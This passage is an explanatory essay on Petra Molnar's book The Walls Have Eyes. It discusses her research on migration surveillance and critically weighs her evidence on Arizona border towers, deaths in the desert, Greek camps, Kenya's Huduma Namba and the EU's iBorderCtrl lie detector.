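# Petra Molnar's The Walls Have Eyes (2024): its argument, fieldwork and reception

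## What is The Walls Have Eyes, and how was it researched?

*The Walls Have Eyes: Surviving Migration in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a non-fiction book about the technology that governments use to watch, sort and stop people who migrate. Its author, Petra Molnar, is a lawyer and anthropologist based in Toronto. The New Press, an American publisher, released it on 21 May 2024, according to Transatlantic Agency's *Happy Publication Day to The Walls Have Eyes* (2024). E. Tendayi Achiume, a former UN Special Rapporteur on racism, wrote the foreword. Molnar argues that states and companies use borders to test risky tools on people with little legal protection, and that the tools later spread to everyone else. She uses the term "people on the move" for refugees, asylum seekers and other migrants, whatever their legal status.

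Petra Molnar's *The Walls Have Eyes* combines legal argument, academic theory, photographs and portraits of individuals over 277 pages. Her line "Racism, technology, and borders create a cruel intersection" gives a fair idea of the tone. Kaelynn Narita (2025), in a review also titled *The Walls Have Eyes*, recommends the book to both academics and general readers. Its working title was still "Artificial Borders" in 2023, when Molnar gave Filip Noubel an email interview in *Why do Western governments delegate border control to AI more and more?*

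### Molnar's route to the subject

Molnar grew up in a low-income migrant family with a single parent. She began studying the flute at seven and meant to make a career of it, as she recalled on the Just Security podcast *The Walls Have Eyes*, but after a year of music at university she switched to anthropology. Around the time of her graduate work, she took jobs in Toronto refugee shelters. In *Petra Molnar on Migration in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Justin Hendrix (2024), she described working the night shift, from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., when she did security, cleaned up and checked in new arrivals. The shelter limited how many diapers staff could hand out per day, and Molnar nearly lost her job for buying a box for a baby girl whose family had just come from Colombia. She told Hendrix that the question she asked herself then, why the system works like this, still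 drives her research.

Molnar went to law school because she wanted to understand power. She then practised at a legal clinic that specialised in violence against women, where she handled family, immigration and refugee cases. After one defeat, a colleague assured her she would grow a thicker skin. She decided she did not want one and moved towards policy and academic work.

Mariel García-Montes (2025), in *Molnar's The Walls Have Eyes*, retells a case from the book about one of Molnar's clients, a young man from the Caribbean who sought to stay in Canada after someone shot at him from a car. He could not remember whether the car was grey or white, and he lost his case. Molnar expects that an automated lie detector would have labelled him a liar even sooner because of the same gap in his memory. But the system that failed him was entirely human, and Molnar does not claim that refugee law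 worked well before automation.

Molnar is associate director of the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Toronto. She also co-created the Migration and Technology Monitor, which began as an archive of work on border technology and grew into a community of researchers, journalists and film-makers. Since 2023 it has run a fellowship for displaced people, whose first five fellows came from Mexico, Venezuela, Uganda, Malaysia and Nepal. Molnar has also campaigned on these issues, including for stricter rules on the use of AI in migration in the European Union's AI Act, so she wrote the book as a participant in the dispute.

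### The Canadian report of 2018

Molnar says she came to technology by accident. She was a research lawyer at the University of Toronto, with what she calls a Wikipedia-level knowledge of algorithms, when an event there on technology and power made her wonder what was going on in immigration. She looked into it with Lex Gill of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies information technology and human rights. Their 88-page report came out on 26 September 2018.

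Gill and Molnar (2018) wrote in *Bots at the Gate* that Canada had been experimenting with automated decisions in immigration since at least 2014. In 2018 the immigration department launched two systems to triage online visitor visa applications, one for China and one for India, according to Lucia Nalbandian's *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2021). Laferrière and McPherson explained in *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC*, a presentation on the pilot project, that the department did this because applications from those two countries were growing fast and the minister had orders to cut processing times. That April, officials had also begun asking companies about AI for humanitarian applications and pre-removal risk assessments, according to CFJC Today's *Federal use of A.I. in visa applications could breach human rights*. People fleeing violence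 often turn to these two procedures as a last resort before deportation.

Gill and Molnar's objection starts from the law. Immigration officers have such wide discretion that two of them can read the same file and reach opposite conclusions, both legally valid. Courts tend to defer to them and procedural safeguards are weak, yet a mistake can send someone back to torture. The government was introducing tools that might help these officers decide whether an application is complete, whether a marriage is genuine, or whether a person is a "risk". The International Human Rights Program warned in *Canada's Adoption of AI in Immigration Raises Serious Rights Implications* (2018), the release that accompanied the report, that such tools can treat appearance, religion or travel patterns as stand-ins for more relevant facts. The bias is then built into a tool that looks neutral. Non-citizens also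 have fewer means than most to fight a bad decision. Gill and Molnar therefore concluded that Canada risked creating "a laboratory for high-risk experiments".

The report made seven recommendations, including that the government freeze new systems until the existing ones met a binding standard, publish a full list of those it already used, set up an independent oversight body, and open its source code by default. The researchers did not reject automation outright. In *A Human Rights Analysis of Automated Decision Making in Canada's Immigration*, her slides on the report, Molnar granted that automated systems may shorten delays and in some cases make decisions easier to explain. The report also contains the initial idea for the later book, in a passage beginning "Technology travels" about how one country's choices become an example for others.

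The two institutions behind the report had filed 27 access-to-information requests in February 2018 and were still waiting for answers when it came out, so Gill and Molnar worked from public statements, policies, records and drafts. They established a risk, but did not have a file in which an algorithm had wrongly refused somebody. Molnar has since said that they "uncovered" a programme nobody knew about, which is a little hard to reconcile with a report that relied partly on the government's own announcements.

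Their forecast that the systems would spread has proved accurate. Nalbandian found that the department was running three of them by 2020, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* records a later project covering visitor visa applications from all countries. A federal directive on automated decisions took effect in 2019, but the thesis *Fair process* (2025) describes Canadian courts as still struggling to judge whether automated immigration decisions are procedurally fair.

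### The law a reader needs

People who fear persecution have the right to seek asylum, or protection in another country. The Refugee Convention, the main treaty on the subject, presupposes that they can leave their own country and reach one where they can make the claim. They must then prove that they are refugees. In her Computer Weekly interview, *Petra Molnar, author of 'The walls have eyes'*, Molnar contrasts this with criminal law, which presumes that an accused person is innocent until proven guilty.

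Non-refoulement is the rule that a state may not return people to a place where they face persecution. A pushback forces people back across a border without letting them claim asylum. Molnar calls pushbacks illegal because they deny people the hearing that would show whether they were in danger. Most of her examples come from the border between Greece and Turkey.

Externalisation has a similar result, because the state stops people before they reach its territory. The United States has for years pushed its controls further south. The EU supplies money and equipment to coastguards and border forces in countries such as Libya and Niger. People who never arrive cannot claim asylum, so the state never has to refuse them. Molnar argued in the Texas Observer's *'Tech Doesn't Just Stay at the Border'* that closing a border like this breaks refugee law, even though the states that do it have signed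 the convention.

Molnar is more cautious about the equipment itself. Asked in the Weizenbaum Institute's *AI and Surveillance at the Border* (2024) whether border technology is legal, she called it an open question. One could argue that most of it is illegal, she said, but there is hardly any law to base that argument on. A drone that spots a boat can guide a rescue or a pushback, and although refugee law forbids pushbacks, very few rules cover the drone.

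### Technology before, at and after the border

Molnar usually presents border technology in the order a traveller meets it. Before people leave their home country, software may scrape their social media accounts and build a risk profile. Her standard example of physical surveillance at the border is the line of fixed towers in Arizona's Sonoran Desert, made by the Israeli company Elbit Systems, which scan for people walking north. After arrival, those whom the authorities detain or monitor may have to wear an electronic ankle shackle.

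Refugee camps fit somewhere in the middle. The main technology there is biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their fingerprints, irises, faces or voices. Both states and aid agencies use it.

The scheme helps show that the border is no longer only a line on the ground, but its categories are too loose to be much use beyond telling that story. Molnar placed AI lie detectors at the border when she spoke to Just Security, but after it when she spoke to the Weizenbaum Institute. She also places the algorithms that sort visa applications after arrival, although many applicants have not yet left home.

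### How Molnar did the research

Molnar worked on the book for about six years, starting in 2018. She lived in Greece for three of those years and also worked on the Polish-Belarusian border, in Kenya near Somalia, in the occupied West Bank and in southern Arizona. Her method was ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods among the people she studies and shares meals with them. She first finds out where authorities are using something new, then goes there, and later returns to fill gaps in her understanding.

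Much of the evidence comes from official visits. But states declare some border areas military zones and keep researchers, lawyers and journalists out of them, as they do with many refugee camps. Molnar says only that research in these places "had to be done in other ways". She also had to consider her own security, because a scandal over the spyware Predator broke in Greece while she was living there.

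Molnar told the Weizenbaum Institute that she has spoken with hundreds of people on the move. She was describing both the book and her work with migrants since 2008, so these conversations may not all have been for the book. The book also draws on interviews with activists and reporters, and on descriptions of the products themselves. García-Montes points out that Molnar had much less access to the people who build and run the systems.

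Molnar devotes an Author's Note to the ethics of telling other people's stories, and Natasha Saunders, in *Book Review*, urges readers not to skip it. Molnar worries about extraction, in which a researcher or journalist flies in, collects traumatic stories, flies out and builds a career on them. Years earlier, she told Alessia Avola in *Interview for 'Notes from the Field'* that before going anywhere she asks whether outsiders have taken information from the community without giving back what they promised.

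Most of the book's stories come from people Molnar has known for years. Her rule for photographs was to show walls, towers and sometimes guards, but not crowds or people in distress, and mostly not faces. She hesitated to tell the story of Little Nasr, a Syrian teenager she drove to Athens, because it meant making herself a character. A Syrian friend who had spent years in a Greek camp wrote the afterword, at her invitation, in a series of WhatsApp messages. Molnar had to remove his name because he had a legal case under way in Germany. She told Just Security that this did not feel good, because it strips a person of agency in the very place meant to restore it.

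### How the chapters work

Most chapters begin in one borderland and then follow the equipment to the people who make it, pay for it or use it next. Saunders describes two examples. Chapter 1 opens in the Sonoran Desert, among watchtowers, drones and rescue beacons linked to the border patrol, and then moves inland to predictive policing, DNA databases and social media monitoring, which are used on citizens as well as migrants. Chapter 6 opens in Hebron, in the West Bank, where Molnar examines how Elbit Systems' technology helps control Palestinians' daily lives. She then follows Elbit and other companies to a defence trade fair in Athens, where stalls offer robot dogs, rifles mounted on surveillance towers and AI lie detectors. Many of the projects on show had received funding from Horizon, the EU's research programme.

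Molnar calls this network of agencies and suppliers the border industrial complex, a term she takes from the journalist Todd Miller. She arranges the chapters to make the network visible through recurring names. Elbit, for example, appears first in Arizona and again in Hebron and Athens. This is good evidence of a shared market. Molnar also makes the stronger claim that a particular tower was tested on Palestinians before it was put up in Arizona, which the recurring names do not show by themselves.

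## What did Molnar find at the borders she visited?

### The towers in Arizona

Molnar worked in southern Arizona, out of Tucson and in the border towns of Nogales, Sasabe and Naco. She told Computer Weekly that locals in Naco remembered playing volleyball across the border, where a huge wall now splits the town. She went into the desert with search-and-rescue groups and saw places where people had died. She also met the Samaritans, volunteers in their seventies and eighties who drive out in jeeps to leave water. She was in the desert in 2022 when the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it wanted robot dogs there.

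US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gave Elbit's American subsidiary the contract for the surveillance towers in March 2014, according to The Avery Review. *Smart Borders or a Humane World?* (Aizeki, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) counts fifty across southern Arizona. Each has day, night and thermal cameras with a range of up to seven and a half miles, and a radar that reaches nearly thirteen. Ten of the towers were for the land of the Tohono O'odham Nation, which spans the border. The tribal government approved them in 2019 after five years of negotiation and despite widespread opposition, according to Blanchfield and Kolowratnik's *Significant Impact*.

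Elbit's towers are a small part of the total. The Intercept (2023) reported that by March 2023 the researcher Dave Maass had mapped nearly 300 towers of all kinds along the US–Mexico border, and nearly 50 more that the government planned. By then, companies such as Anduril were earning large sums by promising software that would automate the surveillance. The build-up has continued since the book came out. In July 2025 Congress set aside about $6.2 billion for border technology, including towers.

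### Do the towers make the desert deadlier?

Molnar's most serious claim about Arizona is that this equipment kills people by pushing them onto more dangerous routes. Her descriptions of the increase in deaths vary. She told Computer Weekly that deaths had nearly tripled since the smart wall arrived. In OpenGlobalRights' *Smart borders kill*, she credited Geoffrey Boyce, Samuel Chambers, Sarah Launius and Alicia Dinsmore with finding "an exponential increase in deaths". By August 2026, in *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death By Design at Automated Borders* (Molnar, 2026), she wrote only that deaths "rose sharply" after the towers came. The research gives much stronger support for an increase in deaths than for the size of the increase she has described.

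The US government adopted the basic idea before the towers existed, in a 1994 strategy called Prevention Through Deterrence. The strategy concentrated agents and barriers in border cities so that anyone crossing illegally would have to use remote desert. Its planners wrote that people there "can find themselves in mortal danger". In 1997 Congress's auditors warned that deaths might rise if the strategy worked.

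No state agency records how people walk through the desert, so Boyce and Chambers studied changes in migrants' routes using the records of No More Deaths, a humanitarian group that leaves water along the trails. They used visits to its water sites between 2012 and 2015 to identify which routes people were abandoning and which were getting busier. They then compared the routes for ruggedness, using slope, jaggedness, vegetation and temperature, and concluded that US policy was pushing people into rougher country, according to Undark's *In the Sonoran Desert, GIS Helps to Map Migrant Deaths* (2021).

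Molnar cites *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary "Funnel Effect" on the U.S.-Mexico Border* (Chambers, Boyce and colleagues, 2021), which deals directly with surveillance in one busy corridor between Arizona and the Mexican state of Sonora. The researchers worked out which ground was visible from the surveillance towers. They used formulas from archaeology and military science to estimate how much energy a person of average weight and walking speed would burn in view of the towers and out of view. They then compared the results with where human remains had been found before and after the surveillance expanded. Walkers were taking longer and more strenuous routes to stay out of sight, and the researchers reported "a significant correlation" between the technology, the routes and the remains.

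In *The corral apparatus*, Boyce and Chambers (2021) modelled walls, checkpoints and towers together in two corridors and again found a relationship with the pattern of deaths. They stress that the government ultimately aims to change people's behaviour, not to kill them. Molnar now goes further than the people she cites, describing the deaths in her 2026 article as the system "actually working as designed".

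US officials often blame the deaths on heat. Chambers, Boyce and Martínez (2022), in *Climate impact or policy choice?*, tested that explanation and found that remains increasingly turn up in places where the body should find it easier to keep cool. In *The contribution of physical exertion to heat-related illness and death*, Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2023) modelled 2,744 deaths from 1990 to 2022 to compare how well exertion and air temperature explained how much a walker's body would have heated up on the way to each site. Exertion explained more than half of the variation in every period. The share explained by air temperature started at 39%, reached 68% in 2014–2019 and then dropped.

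Those percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers calculated the rise in body temperature with a formula that already includes exertion and air temperature. As they acknowledge, some relationship was bound to appear. The results are good evidence that heat alone does not explain the deaths, but they do not measure the effect of the towers.

The 2023 paper is more useful for checking Molnar's "nearly tripling" because it lists, for each year, the remains that the Pima County medical examiner investigated and the Border Patrol's apprehensions in the Tucson sector. The table gives averages calculated from those yearly figures.

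| Fiscal years | What the government added | Remains per year | Remains per 100,000 apprehensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | First border-wide deterrence strategy | 12 | 6 |
| 2000–2005 | Walls and video surveillance in border towns | 134 | 30 |
| 2006–2013 | Inland checkpoints, fixed towers, more prosecutions | 182 | 76 |
| 2014–2019 | Measures aimed at asylum seekers | 128 | 207 |
| 2020–2022 | Expulsions under a Covid health order | 203 | 120 |

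The yearly count nearly tripled, from 70 in 2000 to 199 in 2005, before the fixed towers were built. Video cameras went up in those years, so surveillance may have contributed, along with walls and extra agents. The counts since 2005 don't look exponential, and after Elbit won its contract in 2014, the count stayed below its earlier level until 2020.

The death rate supports Molnar more strongly. It nearly tripled, from 76 per 100,000 apprehensions in 2006–2013 to 207 in 2014–2019. But apprehensions are a poor measure of crossings. If people learn to avoid patrols, apprehensions fall and the rate rises even when no more people die. The rate fell after 2020, when the agency also began counting expulsions and many of the people it expelled tried to cross again.

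The research shows a correlation with a believable mechanism. People avoid the ground that towers can see, and the hidden ground is harder to walk. Chambers's maps also show more bodies in remote areas outside the towers' range, according to Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*. But the towers' effect is hard to separate from that of the checkpoints, patrols and prosecutions that arrived in the same years. The research also covers a single corridor, with no comparison to a similar stretch of border where the government built no towers. And the researchers can only map remains that somebody found, which favours lower ground near roads, although they argue that this bias stayed much the same throughout. One assumption probably works in the other direction, because the 2023 model sends everybody along the easiest path and so may understate the effort of people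 who dodge surveillance.

A separate analysis, *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border*, also finds larger clusters of deaths in Arizona after the Secure Fence Act of 2006, both near the new fencing and far from it. The law authorised fences, vehicle barriers, checkpoints, cameras and drones together, so this analysis cannot isolate the technology's effect either.

The researchers take a side in the debate. Boyce co-wrote *Smart Borders or a Humane World?*, an advocacy report that Molnar's Migration and Technology Monitor endorsed, and No More Deaths wants undocumented migration decriminalised. But the records of remains are public, so anyone can check them. John Mennell, a CBP spokesman, told Undark that smugglers put migrants in danger, that the agency has installed rescue beacons, and that the Border Patrol rescued about 5,000 people in the year to September 2020. He defended the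 technology on popular routes as a way to secure the border against smugglers.

Molnar says that the same funnel effect operates in the Aegean and the Sahara. That may be true, but the Arizona studies cannot establish it, and such studies are much harder to do at sea, where bodies are rarely recovered. Lorenzo Pezzani, who maps deaths in the Mediterranean, told Undark that his team has to study individual disasters instead.

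### CBP One

Asylum seekers in Mexico used a phone app called CBP One to book appointments at US border crossings, and it asked them for a photograph of their face. Molnar told the Texas Observer that the app crashed people's phones and that others had documented "its discriminatory effects on people with darker skin". Aid workers on the Mexican side reported in early 2023 that it often rejected photographs of Haitian and African applicants. These reports are credible, but they don't establish an error rate. The book quotes a similar complaint about border guards, "Their computers hate us too", from Addisu, an Ethiopian who was trying to reach Britain.

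Judith Cabrera, who helps run a migrant centre in Tijuana, described more ordinary obstacles when she joined Molnar on the Just Security podcast in December 2024. Many people had no phone good enough to run the app, and some could not read. A family might depend on its 13-year-old son to handle the app. Fixers charged $1,500 to fill in the form and promised an appointment. Cabrera disliked the digital border, but her centre helped people use the app because they needed it to start an asylum claim.

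The Trump administration ended the appointments on its first day, 20 January 2025, and cancelled existing ones. In March it relaunched the app as CBP Home, which migrants can use to report that they are leaving the country. The right to seek asylum at the border was still suspended a year later, according to WOLA's *U.S.-Mexico Border Update* (2026). People who had struggled with a bad app now had no appointments to book, so the policy did more harm here than the software.

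### Greece

Molnar followed the refugee camp on the island of Samos from the first plans until after it opened in 2021. She calls it the first high-tech refugee camp and one of the epicentres of pushbacks. In August 2024 she gave an interview from outside the fence because she could not get a visitor's permit, as Iason Athanasiadis (2024) mentions in his review *The Walls Have Eyes—Surveillance in the Algorithm Age*.

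The Greek migration ministry uses two systems in camps like this one. Centaur sends pictures from cameras and drones to a control room in Athens and uses software to flag unusual movement. Hyperion controls the gates with cards and fingerprints. In April 2024, a month before the book came out, the Greek data protection authority fined the ministry €175,000 because it had not properly assessed the risks both systems posed to people's data and had not cooperated fully with the investigation. The fine is about the best official support for Molnar's complaint that states install such systems first and consider rights later. But the authority gave the ministry three months to comply and did not order it to switch the systems off.

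Little Nasr, the Syrian teenager whom Molnar drove to Athens, stayed behind in Greece when the authorities pushed back the rest of his group. In a scene that Athanasiadis singles out, Molnar passes several police checkpoints during a Covid lockdown to fetch a child, apparently Little Nasr, who was stranded at the river between Greece and Turkey. The story rests on Molnar's own account, but there is now other evidence of the practice it describes. In January 2025, in *A.R.E. v. Greece*, the European Court of Human Rights found strong indications that Greece had systematically pushed people back to Turkey from the Evros region, which lies along that river.

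Molnar acknowledged to Computer Weekly that it is not always obvious what the technology in Evros is doing. She said its "performance" may matter more, since people change their behaviour when they believe someone is watching. Some even burn their fingertips so that Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database, cannot register them.

Her 2026 article lacks this caution. It begins at the grave of Sumaya Mohammadi, a 28-year-old Afghan, in a cemetery near an Evros village. Molnar writes that cameras, drones and sensors pushed people like Mohammadi into the terrain that killed them. She gives no details of Mohammadi's route, so the link between this death and the equipment is her inference.

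### The Polish–Belarusian border

Molnar has said less about the Polish–Belarusian border. Her fondest memory of it is of the local farmers. They opened their doors to lawyers and journalists in the morning and served them honey cake, she told Just Security. In 2022 Poland finished a steel barrier along much of this border and added cameras and motion sensors. In March 2025 it suspended the right to claim asylum there, with exceptions for groups such as unaccompanied children.

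### Kenya

In Kenya, Molnar found that the state failed to recognise some of its own citizens. Huduma Namba, a scheme the government launched in 2019, was meant to give every resident a single number, tied to biometric data, for using public services. Molnar went to Garissa, near the Somali border, where Somali refugees live alongside Kenyan citizens of Somali descent. Some of these citizens were in a refugee database by mistake, she told Hendrix. A system that relies on that database will treat them as foreigners. The Nubians, a minority who have long had trouble getting Kenyan identity papers, also faced exclusion. Farm workers had trouble too, because years of work in the fields wear down fingerprints until a scanner cannot read them.

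All of these failures can occur without artificial intelligence. The refugee records were wrong and the Nubians' papers were missing before Huduma Namba, but the scheme threatened to make such errors affect access to every public service at once. Kenya's Dadaab and Kakuma refugee camps had earlier been among the first places to register people biometrically.

The Nubian Rights Forum and other groups sued over Huduma Namba, and in January 2020 Kenya's High Court allowed the scheme to continue only if the government first put a proper legal framework in place. It also barred the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates. The judges accepted that the scheme might exclude some people, but they did not think this made the whole scheme unconstitutional. In October 2021 the High Court ruled that the rollout of the cards was unlawful because the government had not assessed the risks to people's data.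 A new government dropped Huduma Namba and introduced a successor, Maisha Namba, in 2023. The scheme Molnar describes had therefore ended before her book appeared, but a new ID number does not by itself help Kenyans whose names are in the wrong database.

### Hebron and the origin of the towers

Molnar visited the occupied West Bank in the spring of 2023. In Hebron, where Israeli soldiers guard settlers in the middle of a Palestinian city, she examined Blue Wolf, an app that soldiers use to photograph Palestinians. The pictures go into the army's facial recognition database, which soldiers can use to look up the history of a person in the street. Athanasiadis writes that the app "gamifies" the work. In 2021, former soldiers had told The Washington Post that their units competed to take the most photographs. In May 2023, Amnesty International described a related system, Red Wolf, which scans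 faces at Hebron's checkpoints. This independent evidence makes Blue Wolf one of the better documented systems in the book.

Her claim about Elbit is shakier. She told the Texas Observer that the company's Arizona towers were "first tested out in Palestine". She told Hendrix, more loosely, that Elbit had tested technology on Palestinians and then sold it. In 2026 she wrote of firms that market "technologies battle-tested in Palestine for deployment in Arizona".

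The looser versions are easy to accept. Elbit supplied surveillance equipment for Israel's barrier in the West Bank years before it won the Arizona contract, and that experience helps a company sell. Showing that this particular tower was tried on Palestinians first would require a trial record or purchasing document that names the same system, and Molnar has not pointed to one in her interviews or her later articles. The contract itself supports her wider argument in a different way. The Avery Review notes that it required Elbit to test the towers where they stood in Arizona, so people crossing or living in the Sonoran Desert were part of a trial regardless of what had happened in the West Bank.

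### The trade fairs

At the World Border Security Congress, Molnar watched companies pitch their equipment to governments. Her badge identified her as an academic, and sellers brushed her off. This limits what she could learn there, because a stall shows what a company hopes to sell but not who has bought it or whether it works.

CBP and its sister agency for immigration enforcement, ICE, issued 105,997 contracts worth $55.1 billion between 2008 and 2020, according to Aizeki and colleagues. Those contracts cover far more than cameras and software. Molnar points out that many of the firms in this business are small and little known.

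She does get to speak to people in the industry on other occasions, and she told Hendrix that she likes to begin with "cheeky questions". She asks who in the room is a data scientist and who writes code. Then she asks who has ever been to a refugee camp, and few have.

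## Why does Molnar call borders testing grounds, and what does she want done?

Molnar calls borders testing grounds because she thinks states and companies use them to try out technology they could not get away with trying on citizens. Saunders quotes the book's description of experiments "that would not otherwise be allowed in other spaces or tested out on citizens".

Border officials have wide legal discretion. Molnar told the Texas Observer that this lets agencies bring in new tools without public scrutiny, and that lawyers and journalists tend to find out only once the tools are in use. Governments can refuse to answer questions by citing national security, and their suppliers can cite intellectual property.

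The people these technologies are tested on can't easily object. They cannot vote in the country that is watching them, and they may not want to annoy the officials who will decide their case. In refugee camps, they may also depend on the agency that runs the test. Narita cites the book's example of IrisGuard, a company that piloted eye recognition in camps in Jordan. Molnar also points to the UN refugee agency, which collected data from Rohingya refugees and passed it to the government of Myanmar, which they had fled. She told Computer Weekly that this was inadvertent.

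When a tool harms someone, the company that built it and the agency that bought it can each deny responsibility. Molnar calls the result a vacuum, which fairly describes how they deflect blame, but the law does not always let them. The Greek data protection authority, for example, held the migration ministry responsible for the surveillance in its camps. The main thing people on the move lack is a regulator or court that will take up their case in time.

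Molnar also points to the money involved. She told the Weizenbaum Institute that the border industrial complex is worth around $70 billion, but she gave no year and did not explain what the figure includes. Such estimates vary enormously with the definition. openDemocracy's *Creation of border security state* cites an old forecast of $544 billion by 2018 for a "homeland security market" that included cybercrime, piracy and drug trafficking. Molnar's figure therefore shows little more than that the business is large.

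She thinks these profits also influence what gets built. She told Hendrix that companies offer a drone or an algorithm as the solution to migration when they could be using AI to identify racist border guards. She makes a good point about what companies don't build, but governments may be the main reason for it. A state that wants to keep people out will buy equipment for that purpose, whoever sells it. Molnar accepts that states have this motive, so her argument does not depend on companies being in charge.

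### Did the robot dogs come from the border?

Finally, Molnar argues that border technology spreads from migrants to everyone else. Her favourite example is the robot dog, which Homeland Security announced for the Mexican border in 2022 and the New York police unveiled in 2023.

The New York police leased a robot dog from Boston Dynamics in 2020 and used it in the Bronx in early 2021, before the Homeland Security announcement. They gave it up that April after a public outcry, then reintroduced the technology in 2023. Homeland Security was testing a different machine, made by Ghost Robotics. So border use did not come first, and there is no sign that it led the police to buy theirs.

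The episode does support another part of her argument. New Yorkers complained, and the police dropped the robot within months, but people crossing the Sonoran Desert have no comparable way to get one removed.

A better example of border technology spreading is the Predator drone that CBP flew over protests in Minneapolis in May 2020, which it had acquired to patrol borders. Molnar mentions facial recognition in stadiums and at protests, but in her interviews she does not trace either use back to a border. She also says that companies adapt military equipment for border use, which would make the border an intermediate stage in the spread.

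Lie detectors are stronger evidence that governments experiment at borders. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, list a British trial of facial and thermal analysis at immigration desks in 2011 and tests of an eye-tracking system at the southern US border. But they also mention that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, tried a voice-based lie detector for three years and dropped it after spending £2.4 million. So a welfare office can be a testing ground too.

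### iBorderCtrl, the EU's lie detector

iBorderCtrl was a research project on screening non-EU travellers at land borders. It ran from 1 September 2016 to 31 August 2019, according to KEMEA's *i-BORDER Ctrl*, a page by one of the 13 partners, and the EU paid about €4.5 million for it. Border guards in Hungary, Latvia and Greece took part in the pilots, which used volunteers. García-Montes describes the lie detector as "deployed" in the EU, but it never got beyond this stage. Molnar's dates are off as well. She told the Weizenbaum Institute that Europe tested AI lie detectors at around the time of the 2022 robot-dog announcement.

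The traveller would register at home and answer questions from an animated border guard in front of a webcam. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes how the software analysed the video one second at a time, recording 38 features of the face, eyes and head, such as whether the left eye was half closed. A neural network then gave each second a score from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive), and the system averaged the scores for each answer. An average of −0.05 or less counted as truthful, +0.05 or more as deceptive, and anything in between as "unknown". At the border, a guard would scan the traveller's QR code, see the result and decide whether to ask more questions.

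The developers trained and tested the network on 32 volunteers, who each packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions. Fifteen told the truth, and the other 17 had a false identity and a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs, hidden in a perfume box. The animated guard was still only a picture, and a human operator controlled the questions.

The network was right about 96% of the time when it had been trained on other seconds of the same person's interview. That figure is little guide to its accuracy on strangers, so the developers held back one truthful and one deceptive volunteer, trained the network on the other 30, and repeated this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. Average accuracy fell to 75.55% for the truthful volunteers and 73.66% for the deceptive ones. Results for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%, so the averages are unreliable. O'Shea and colleagues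 acknowledged that they had too little data, and that women and people of Asian or Arabic background were underrepresented.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik worked out what those averages would mean at a real border if 5% of travellers lied. Out of 1,000 people, 50 would be liars, and the system would catch about 37 of them. It would also flag about 232 of the 950 honest travellers. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged person is lying is:

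(0.7366 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7366 × 0.05 + 0.2445 × 0.95) ≈ 0.137

That is about one in seven. The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of travellers lie. If about a quarter lied, a flag would be right half the time. A screening tool with a low hit rate can still be useful if a flag leads only to a few more questions. But here guards would have to question more than a quarter of all travellers, and 13 of the 50 liars would still get through. These figures also assume that the tool would perform as well at a border as it did in the laboratory.

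A reporter tried the system at the Serbian–Hungarian border for The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019). She answered 16 questions honestly, and the system judged four of her answers false, though one person's test cannot establish an error rate. A Hungarian policeman told her the result suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. She got her score only by filing a request under European privacy law, and most travellers would not have known there was a result to ask for. The project argued on its website that problems of discrimination or dignity "cannot occur" because the test was voluntary, but that defence would no longer apply if the test became compulsory.

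### The client who forgot the colour of a car

Molnar compares the lie detector with the hearing of her Caribbean client, who could not recall whether a car was grey or white. In García-Montes's retelling, the software might have relied entirely on that question.

iBorderCtrl did not work like that. It scored faces and had no means of noticing that a story had a gap in it. The questions in the published experiment dealt with names, birthplaces and luggage, and the project was meant for ordinary border checks, which are very different from an asylum hearing. The system might well have flagged Molnar's client, but because of how he looked while he answered.

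Her broader objection is much stronger. In OpenGlobalRights she asks how such a system could deal with trauma or with differences in how cultures communicate. The published experiment gives no reason to think it could, since its liars were volunteers playing a part. Molnar told Computer Weekly that when she once raised this with academics involved in the lie detectors, they were distressed and said they had not thought about any of it. She also notes, citing the scholar Hilary Evans Cameron, that human officers misjudge people in similar ways.

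### What the court case revealed

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for the project's documents. The agency refused most of the request in January 2019, and he sued that March. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour. The agency had to publish general assessments of the ethics and legality of automated lie detection (EU Reporter, 2021), but it could withhold the assessments of iBorderCtrl's own technology and the reports on its results, to protect commercial interests.

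Breyer appealed and lost in September 2023. According to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, the Court of Justice accepted that there can be a genuine public interest in EU-funded research, but did not think it outweighed the companies' interests here. Both rulings were about access to documents, and neither court decided whether the lie detector itself was legal.

Breyer, a campaigner writing about his own lawsuit, claims in *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* that the released papers prove everybody involved knew using the technology would be illegal and unethical. *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) claims more narrowly that a document shows beneficiaries of EU research money pushing for changes in the law so that authorities could use prohibited technologies. This is some of the best evidence for Molnar's view that the people who build these systems also try to influence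 policy. The secrecy also supports her argument, because the study of the experiment's ethical risks could stay secret even though the public paid for the experiment and travellers took part in it.

### The governments' defence

Governments defend border technology as a way to save time, improve security and rescue people. The aims listed in CORDIS's official summary of iBorderCtrl, *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, include shorter waits, fewer illegal crossings and fewer "subjective errors" by guards. The aim of reducing guards' errors deserves a serious answer, because Molnar herself complained in her 2018 report that human officers are inconsistent. Wasiq Khan, one of the lie detector's developers, told Communications of the ACM that deception involves cues that people cannot easily observe. He and his colleagues later recorded 100 volunteers.

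Molnar, who has practised in the refugee system, agrees that it is slow and opaque, but she calls the technology a Band-Aid. Faster decisions are no improvement if they are wrong, and when iBorderCtrl's developers published their results, they had tested the lie detector on only nine pairs of volunteers it had not been trained on.

CBP can point to its rescue beacons in the desert, and American Democrats have presented smart borders as more humane than a wall. Molnar replies that deaths rose after the towers went up, and that governments use drones for surveillance when they could use them for rescue at sea.

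### Can it fail and still be dangerous?

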